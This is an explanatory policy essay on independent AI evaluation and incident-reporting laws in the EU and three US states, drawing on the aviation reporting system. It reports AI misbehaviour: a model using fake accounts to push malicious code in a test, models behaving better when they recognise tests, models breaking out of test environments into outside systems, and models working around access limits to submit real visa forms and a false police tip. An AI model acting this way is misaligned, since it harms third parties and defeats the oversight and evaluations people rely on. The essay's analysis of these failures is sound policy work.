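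Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but they attributed it mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, because a safety argument based on limited capabilities will stop holding as models become more capable.

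Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report. Those examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence implied. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring and could not have discovered the error. Because of the review, the public knows that the missing evidence counts against the monitoring, but not how strong that evidence is.

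METR's access has grown since then. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access like an employee's. The company reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help attackers or competitors, but could let outsiders see it and publish their conclusions. In the first assessment under this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a great deal, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

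Even so, comparing the two versions showed that the public wording was misleading, though defensible. In public, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, described it as more likely too high than too low, and called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Only someone with both documents can catch this kind of problem.

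Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists could then judge the hard questions themselves, and would only have to trust that the evaluator was not lying. This has proved difficult even in her own work. METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code, so outsiders could assess the reasoning but could not rerun the investigation.

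### Leaked questions, recognised tests and dependent evaluators

Published questions leak into training data. Suppose a chatbot would get 70% of 1,000 medical questions right without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 300. It scores 79%, and the usual error bars of about 2.5 points either way don't account for the memorised answers. Keeping questions in escrow helps, but they lose their value once a developer has seen enough of them, and secrecy stops the public from repeating the test. A workable compromise is to publish old questions along with the method for writing new ones, so that anyone who doubts the score can write a fresh set. If the score drops sharply on the fresh questions, the old ones had probably leaked.

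A model that recognises a test and behaves better because of it is harder to deal with. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether this improvement came from training or from the models recognising the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both accept the result but disagree about what it means for ordinary use. Anthropic's risk report lists models' awareness of being tested among its limitations.

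If a model recognises 99% of 30,000 trials as tests and always behaves well when it does, only 300 trials provide information about ordinary use, and the upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. More trials of the same kind barely help. Evaluators can instead search records of what models did in real work. One of the four claims Apollo will examine is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. Such a search depends on the quality of the records, and it can only happen once the model is already in use.

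The last objection concerns the evaluators. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has only authority that Anthropic could take back. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges argues that conflict-of-interest rules for accountants would probably disqualify it.

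METR's record suggests that closeness has not stopped it from criticising developers, since it published critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in May and October 2026. But a company with a veto can block the worst reviews, so published criticism is weak evidence that evaluators are free to criticise. Better contract terms help. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm it.

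Gyges is right about authority, however, because developers still decide how much outsiders see. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to give evaluators the same access as an employee, and that the November agreements fall short of this. Only a law could take that decision about access away from the company. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended "trust but verify", with independent checks on developers' safety claims and legal protection for outside evaluators. California's SB 53 followed that approach, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of how to carry out the law, concludes that the state still needs to strengthen the evaluation system that would check those claims.

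## The case for a legal duty to report serious incidents to government

Developers control much of what outsiders can test, and even more of what outsiders learn after release. The father in the insulin example knows about one wrong dose, while the developer can search millions of conversations for others like it and knows whether its staff had already noticed the problem. But reporting the problem could bring the developer lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity. People who favour a legal duty therefore argue that governments cannot rely on developers to report incidents voluntarily.

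Because publication was voluntary, only OpenAI was exposed to criticism over its child-safety classifier. Voluntary incident reporting could put a candid developer in the same position. Suppose two developers each have 40 serious incidents in a year, and one reports 36 of them while the other reports 4. The more candid company looks nine times as dangerous to the public. If both obeyed a law requiring them to report every serious incident, the two figures would be comparable.

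New York's legislators made a similar case in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which gave the state's AI safety law its present form. They noted that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing information that is consistent and sufficient". They also argued that the government needs prompt reports to learn of new dangers in time to act. In California, Bommasani and colleagues had already recommended a system for reporting adverse events, so that the state could see what AI systems did after release and update its rules.

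The most detailed proposal came earlier, in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Dixon and Frase looked at how health care, cybersecurity and transport collect reports. Health care relied on voluntary reporting, which missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government had begun to replace voluntary standards with mandatory reporting in selected areas. Transport had mandatory reporting and boards that investigated the causes of accidents and recommended changes.

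These comparisons show that voluntary systems leave gaps, but they are weaker evidence that a mandatory system for AI would fill those gaps. Harm from a chatbot's wrong answer can be harder to recognize than a plane crash because it may look like a parent's mistake.

Dixon and Frase did not think that a legal duty would be enough by itself. They proposed a hybrid system with three parts:

- Mandatory reporting, in which the law requires organisations to report certain incidents.
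- Voluntary reporting, for incidents outside the legal duty.
- Citizen reporting, through which the public, journalists and watchdog groups can report what they find.

Each part would cover some of what the others miss. An injured person, for example, can report an injury that the developer has never heard of. The public databases available at the time relied on people submitting news stories. By September 2023 the AI Incident Database had linked 2,813 reports to 547 incidents, which were unlikely to include failures that never reached the news. The database also classified harm differently from its main counterpart, so the two were hard to combine.

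Dixon and Frase wanted one authority to set minimum requirements that each agency could adapt to its own field, and an independent board to investigate the worst cases. The laws passed since then contain parts of this plan, but none creates a separate investigation board.

### The European Union's two duties

The EU AI Act imposes separate reporting duties on providers of high-risk AI systems and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. High-risk systems are mainly those used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring or credit scoring, or for safety functions in regulated products.

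The duty for high-risk systems is in the European Union's *Article 73*. It covers serious incidents, which the Act defines as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

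The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. If the provider does not have all the facts, it can send an incomplete report and finish it later.

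The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety, in the country where the incident happened. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Meanwhile, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This rule matters because a developer could overwrite the faulty version the same day.

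Where other EU laws already require equivalent reports, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices. A company that sold an insulin calculator as a medical device would report a dangerous dose under the medical device rules instead.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It did not postpone Article 73, which has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*.

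Even so, the duty probably binds very few companies yet, because the EU has postponed the provisions that determine which systems count as high-risk. Under the Omnibus, the Act will generally apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start only if its design changes significantly after that date. A company that launches a hiring tool in December 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore still not be subject to Article 73 in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

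The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, now has sole authority over most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Once the rules apply, a developer that builds a hiring tool on its own model will report serious incidents to the AI Office, while a recruitment company that builds one on another developer's model will report to a national authority.

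The AI Office can fine these companies for breaking any provision of the Act that applies to them, including the duty to report. Under the Act, each member state sets its own penalties for other providers of high-risk systems that fail to report.

Article 55 of the Act already requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, that the duty covers any company that used at least 10^25 calculations to train a model available in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

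"Without undue delay" is vague, so Commitment 9 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets deadlines. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed at least its safety chapter. Meta has not, so it must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and the Commission could enforce the underlying duty from a year later.

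### California, New York and Illinois

The three American laws apply to fewer developers and fewer events. They cover "frontier" models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Their developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
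- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

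Under these definitions, no state would require a report if a chatbot's advice killed one child. Nor would any state require a report of the theft of a model's weights unless someone was hurt, whereas the EU's Code requires one within five days. Only the fourth kind of incident must be reported even without injury or damage.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

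New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S08828* (2026) dates the final amendments to 27 March 2026. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it did. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can add reporting requirements through regulation.

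Illinois followed in July. It was also the first state to require annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The version of the bill in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

Incident reporting in Illinois seems to begin on 1 January 2027, though lawyers' summaries differ. Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes most of the law as taking effect on that date, with only the safety frameworks and audits following later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to list incident reports among the duties that start in 2028, but the bill's section on reporting contains no such date.

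The different deadlines matter less than they might seem to. If engineers learn on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027 that their model has probably escaped their control and injured someone, their company has until Thursday morning to report to New York and Illinois, and until 16 March to report to California. Once it has written two reports, it has little reason to hold back the third. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, since developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states.

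All three states also require large developers to submit regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. A state could learn of a danger from these summaries before an incident occurs.

### The rules side by side

| | EU: high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU: general-purpose models (Article 55 and the Code) | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
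| **Start date** | August 2026, with little effect before December 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| **Who reports** | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of models with systemic risk | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| **Trigger** | Serious incident | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
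| **Deadline** | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| **Recipient** | National authority or AI Office | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
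| **Confidentiality** | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Same | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests |
| **Maximum penalty** | Set by member states; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover where the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

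The EU's percentage-based penalty can be far larger than the states' fines for big companies. For a developer with €50 billion in annual turnover, 3% is €1.5 billion, while a first missed report in any of the three states would cost at most $1 million. These figures don't show how often authorities will impose such penalties.

The state penalties also have a gap. Every frontier developer must report, but the fines for failing to do so apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money would have the same duty as Google but would not face these fines.

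### Room for a federal system, and rules elsewhere

Each state lets developers follow a federal reporting system instead of its own if the state has designated the federal system as at least roughly equivalent. Under New York's section on reporting, the federal rules can be a guidance document rather than a statute, and a developer that chooses to follow the guidance breaks state law if it then fails to do so. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on the developers that opt into it. The practices that three federal agencies issued in October 2026 would qualify only if a state judged them strict enough. New York would still require copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal system that also requires independent audits.

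It is uncertain whether such a federal system will emerge. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, but there are signs of agreement among the states. The paper lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws.

China's duty, by contrast, focuses on content. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. A wrong insulin dose from a chatbot is not obviously illegal content, so the provider might not have to report it.

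### What a report contains

The states' reporting forms must cover only four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. An official could read such a report in a minute and know whom to call. But a developer could fill in all four fields without naming the version of the model or explaining why it failed, so the official would need to ask follow-up questions. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but they are not required to.

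The EU's Code requires a fuller account, which according to Kodama and Chen includes a root cause analysis, the chain of events, any related patterns the developer found while monitoring its model, and the corrective measures it has taken or recommends. The developer must keep its records for at least five years. In November 2025 the Commission published a template with fields for this information, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that submitting the form is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure a company's lawyers, but the facts in the report could still be damaging.

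The European Commission drafted a separate template for high-risk systems and published it for comment in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). According to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025), this template has five sections, starting with administrative information, the system and the incident. Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version of the guidance to apply from August 2026.

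Separate forms for each law make it hard to count incidents across countries. The OECD has tried to solve this with a common reporting framework of 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. They include the type and severity of the harm, the people affected, the industry and the AI system involved. In its draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) said the Act's incident monitoring would align with the OECD framework "wherever possible".

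Dixon and Frase would go further towards a single form, with a standard core of information in every report and additions for particular fields, such as extra privacy protection for medical cases. They also suggest that software could collect some technical details automatically. A developer's system could attach the model version, settings and time of the conversation to a report, so the person filling it in would not have to find or remember them.

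A shorter form can be better, particularly in the first few days. If a model is helping to shut down a power grid, the authorities need to know at once but can learn the root cause later. The Code therefore separates the first report from the later ones.

### One incident on the Code's clock

Suppose the insulin case happens in the EU in 2027. The father uses a pharmacy chain's app, which runs on a general-purpose model from a developer that has signed the Code. His daughter has a seizure and spends a week in intensive care.

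**1 February.** The father complains to the pharmacy chain. The developer knows nothing yet, so its deadline has not started to run.

On **9 February**, the chain forwards the complaint and a copy of the conversation. The developer can see that its model recommended the dose. Because the girl suffered serious harm to her health, the first report is due within 15 days, by 24 February. If she had died, it would be due by 19 February.

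On 22 February, the developer sends its first report to the AI Office, giving the dates, the harm, the model version and what it knows of the chain of events. It says it has added a temporary instruction telling the model to ask about recent injections. It does not yet know why the model failed to ask.

On **22 March**, four weeks have passed and the incident is still unresolved, so an update is due. Engineers have found that a version released in December asks fewer follow-up questions when a prompt is short. They have also found 60 similar conversations and are trying to learn whether anyone else was hurt.

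**19 April.** In its next update, due today, the developer reports that a retrained version asks the question reliably in tests, and that two more families have described dangerous lows after following the chatbot's advice.

On 30 April, the developer releases the retrained version and considers the incident resolved. It then has 60 days, until 29 June, to submit a final report.

**29 June.** The final report explains the root cause, the pattern across the three families and the repair. It arrives 140 days after the developer first learned of the case.

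The longest early delay was the eight days the complaint spent at the pharmacy chain. The Code's deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a developer that hears little from its deployers will have few deadlines to meet. To reduce this problem, signatories must tell deployers and users how to report incidents to them. The Act itself requires deployers of high-risk systems to alert the provider immediately, but the EU postponed that rule along with the other high-risk rules.

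How much the AI Office learns also depends on what "resolved" means. If the developer had decided that its temporary instruction of 22 February resolved the incident, it could have skipped the monthly updates and sent a final report by 23 April. The AI Office might then never have heard about the two other families, unless the developer kept investigating.

None of these reports goes to other families or rival developers. The AI Office could act on what it learns, but the duty to report does not itself require the developer to warn anyone else.

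### What authorities have published so far

As of early December 2026, the reporting laws have produced almost no public information about incidents. Each of the three states must publish an annual summary of the reports it has reviewed, but California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. SB 53 has applied for most of a year, and California has not yet published an official figure for how many critical safety incidents developers have reported. The reports are exempt from public records requests, so a journalist cannot force the state to release them.

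Even the summaries may reveal little. They must be anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If California received only one report in 2026, almost any useful detail might identify the company, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. Officials may therefore feel they have to keep the description vague. A summary that listed no incidents would also be hard to interpret. It could mean that none occurred, or that developers failed to notice them or chose not to report them.

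The states also let anyone report a critical safety incident through the official channel that developers use. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the others.

In the EU, national authorities must pass every report under Article 73 to the Commission, but the article does not require anyone to publish a summary. When the AI Office finds that a company it supervises has broken the rules for AI systems, the Omnibus does require the office to publish its decision, including the company's name and any fine. The public could therefore learn that a company had failed to report an incident but hear nothing about companies that reported theirs on time.

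## The case for confidential reports and warnings shared between developers

The person who can best explain an incident is often the one who made the mistake and has the most to lose by describing it. Supporters of confidential reporting therefore want a channel in which nobody can use a report against its author. They also think a report is largely wasted if the office that first receives it doesn't share it, because others may unknowingly be running the same risk.

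A plane crash persuaded people in US aviation of both points. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport near Washington, descended too early and flew into a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people on board died. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

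### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975 and promised leniency to people who used it. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports, because it knew aviation and had no power to punish anyone. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and NASA runs it with a contractor's staff, many of them experienced pilots and air traffic controllers.

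Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else in aviation can report a hazard or their own mistake. Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from another source, such as radar. In that case it can record a violation, but under its Advisory Circular 00-46 it will not fine the person or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

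- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the day they knew or should have known about it.

A pilot who accidentally climbs above an assigned altitude and reports it four days later would normally keep their licence. This protection would not apply if the pilot climbed too high on purpose to save time, or if the plane crashed.

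The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip and returns it, so the pilot has proof of having reported and NASA no longer holds the name. But NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the name attached. Before the other reports enter the public database, staff also remove company names and make details such as the exact time less precise.

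Two analysts read each report within about three working days. They may call the reporter with questions, but only until NASA returns the identification strip. If they see a hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the airport, manufacturer or FAA office responsible, though NASA cannot order a repair. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports so that other pilots can learn from them.

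ASRS receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has collected more than two million since 1976, which suggests people trust it. Its effect on safety is harder to establish. Individual alerts have led to corrections, and researchers have used the database to study problems such as fatigue and misheard instructions. Deaths on US airlines have also fallen greatly since the 1970s, but airlines adopted better engines, training and collision-warning equipment over the same period, so we can't tell from the fall alone how much the reports contributed.

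The reports are also weak evidence of how common a problem is. NASA warns users of the database that reports are voluntary and that nobody has confirmed most of them. If reports of a mistake double, pilots may be making it twice as often, or they may just be reporting it more because they read about it in the newsletter. Airline pilots file most of the reports, so the system collects less information about mechanics' mistakes. The waiver probably skews the reports further, since a pilot has more reason to report an error that radar may have caught than one that nobody saw.

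Anonymity would be harder to preserve in a similar system for AI because there are few frontier developers. An unnamed airline pilot could be any of tens of thousands of people, but a report about a frontier model could reveal its developer, just as California's anonymous summaries might. Engineers at AI companies would also need protection from their employer, which a waiver from a regulator would not provide.

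### How a warning should travel

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known reporting scheme for AI. Developers would report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Other developers could then manage their own risks better, and policymakers could write more targeted rules.

These recipients need different information at different times. In the insulin case, a good warning would go through six steps.

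1. **Detection.** The developer receives the pharmacy chain's complaint and searches for similar conversations.
2. **Triage.** Staff reproduce the fault, estimate how many people it has reached and decide how urgent it is. They don't need the root cause yet.
3. **Notice to affected parties.** Families who received such an answer get a message that evening telling them what to watch for and whom to call.
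4. **Notice to deployers and other developers.** The pharmacy chain learns which version is faulty and how to switch off dosing advice. Rival developers get the pattern, which is that the chatbot skips its question about recent insulin when the prompt is short, along with some test questions. They don't need the girl's name.
5. **Corrective action.** The developer repairs the model and tells everyone it warned, so that they can test the repair and remove their workarounds.
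6. **Public summary.** Once people can no longer be hurt by the details, the developer publishes the fault, the harm and the fix.

The fourth step can come before the fifth here because nobody could use an insulin fault as a weapon. If the fault let people get instructions for making a pathogen, the developer would have to tell fewer people until it had a fix.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same design. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 in flight. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded about 171 planes until their operators had inspected them.

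Medical device makers usually write to users themselves. In November 2019, Medtronic warned people with certain MiniMed 600-series insulin pumps that a broken or missing retainer ring could make the pump deliver too much or too little insulin. The company asked them to inspect the ring and stop using the pump if the ring was damaged. Two years later, it offered to replace every pump that had the older type of ring, damaged or not.

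| | Airworthiness directive | Medical-device safety notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Who issues it** | The regulator | Usually the manufacturer, which must also tell the regulator |
| **Who has to act** | Everyone who operates an affected aircraft | Hospitals, clinicians and patients, following the manufacturer's instructions |
| **If someone ignores it** | Flying the aircraft breaks federal law | The notice itself usually carries no penalty for the user |
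| **Main weakness** | The regulator may order the wrong remedy | The notice may not reach every user, or users may not act on it |

A safety directive can reach the right airlines quickly and still require too little, as one did in 2018. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual telling pilots what to do if the plane wrongly pushed its nose down. The software that caused the problem stayed in the planes. Four months later, another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

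Unlike companies in both industries, an AI developer that runs its own chatbot can repair it for every user at once, without asking anyone to inspect anything. It cannot do this for a model that people have downloaded, so those users would need something like Medtronic's letter, and the developer may not know who they are. Both kinds of notice are also tied to a particular product. The insulin study found the same fault in four models, and the other developers would not have learned from a letter to one company's customers that they should check their own.

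### What developers have shared with each other

The Frontier Model Forum is the main private channel between large developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

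The announcement described what members could share but didn't report how many warnings they had sent or faults they had repaired, so it shows that the companies agreed to a channel but gives little evidence of whether the channel has prevented anything. The Forum focuses on threats to public safety and national security, so a fault in insulin advice might not qualify. A pharmacy chain that pays to use a member's model is not part of the agreement and would depend on the developer to pass on a warning.

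The clearest public example of a warning that changed another developer's behaviour was itself made publicly. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic responded by reviewing its own past tests, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. On 30 July, it disclosed three similar break-ins and urged other laboratories to review their tests too.

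Anthropic might not have looked for those break-ins when it did if OpenAI had told only a regulator. This supports sharing warnings but weakens the case for keeping them confidential, since OpenAI published under its own name. Supporters of confidentiality can reply that the break-in OpenAI disclosed had an outside victim and would have been hard to keep quiet. Developers have much less reason to publish a close call that nobody outside the company noticed, and confidentiality would matter most for those events.

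### The federal practices of October 2026

The US government began building its own channels in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. NIST writes technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA works to protect the country's computer systems and infrastructure.

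The practices concern control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's controls, security measures, or explicit or implicit policies. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the agencies do not treat its actions as the primary cause of a control incident. They also define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

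A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. The press release from NSA (2026) makes this unclear by describing control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A developer that relied on the press release might fail to report an agent that disabled its own monitoring inside the company, although the full definition covers this case.

Reporting is the last of the guidance's five stages and has three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government, and sharing information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for developers to tell the three agencies about incidents and near misses. Useful reports depend on the earlier stages. Developers should define in advance what counts as an incident and how to score its severity, and open a channel for affected outsiders. They should also preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly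 alter, and look for root causes.

The reporting stage has no separate heading for other developers. They could learn from what a company publishes or what an agency decides to pass on, but by then the company may have removed the details they need. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a workshop held in May with more than 400 participants, lists information sharing as an area for future work, along with clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users.

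### The White House task force

Separately, President Trump formed a federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 9 October, the task force told AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

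The task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. But its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. A company that stayed silent would risk angering the administration, but any other consequences are unclear.

Later that month, the task force assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to design the disclosure process. Hoefer reports that it will cover breaches, hacks and other incidents, a wider range than the control incidents in the agencies' guidance. The task force has a 120-day deadline, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That deadline would fall around February 2027.

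Stan also quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The FAA's experience in 1975 suggests that such a warning will lead companies to file formal notices but not to give candid accounts of close calls. The task force may have recognised this. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an item on a software vendor's news page, reports that the task force has since urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If that account is right, the effect depends on the conditions attached to the limit. The FAA's waiver is credible because pilots can read in advance exactly when it applies.

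NIST, an existing government agency, could do for AI what NASA does for aviation. It understands the technology and does not punish companies. It could receive the reports, remove identifying details and send warnings to every developer, while other agencies kept their powers to investigate accidents and crimes. Developers might still hesitate to report incidents if the same reports also went to the White House.

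### Anthropic's report of 9 October

The events that prompted the task force's demand show how long a warning can take. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which its Claude models exploited a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around access restrictions. The company judged their impact minimal. It briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved.

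In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. Hoefer reports that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them and said that no systems were compromised. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that this incident prompted the task force's first action.

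In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was the Philadelphia police department's page on unsolved murders, where the model sent a false tip from a supposed witness. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip went to spam, and no homicide investigator received it.

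| | Visa forms | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | One in May and 19 in August 2026 | 18 July 2026 |
| **Anthropic detected it** | Not in the State Department's account | 28 September |
| **Agency notified** | 8 October | 7 October |
| **Total delay** | At least 130 days after the first form and 38 after the last | 81 days |

The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. Under a rule like New York's, which requires a report within 72 hours of discovery, the police would have heard by 1 October, still 75 days after the event. Better monitoring could therefore have saved far more time than a stricter deadline.

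Neither case appears to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody died or was injured and the models did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls. Both look like control incidents under the federal guidance, but the agencies did not publish that guidance until a week later. So the public learned of these cases largely because Anthropic chose to publish them.

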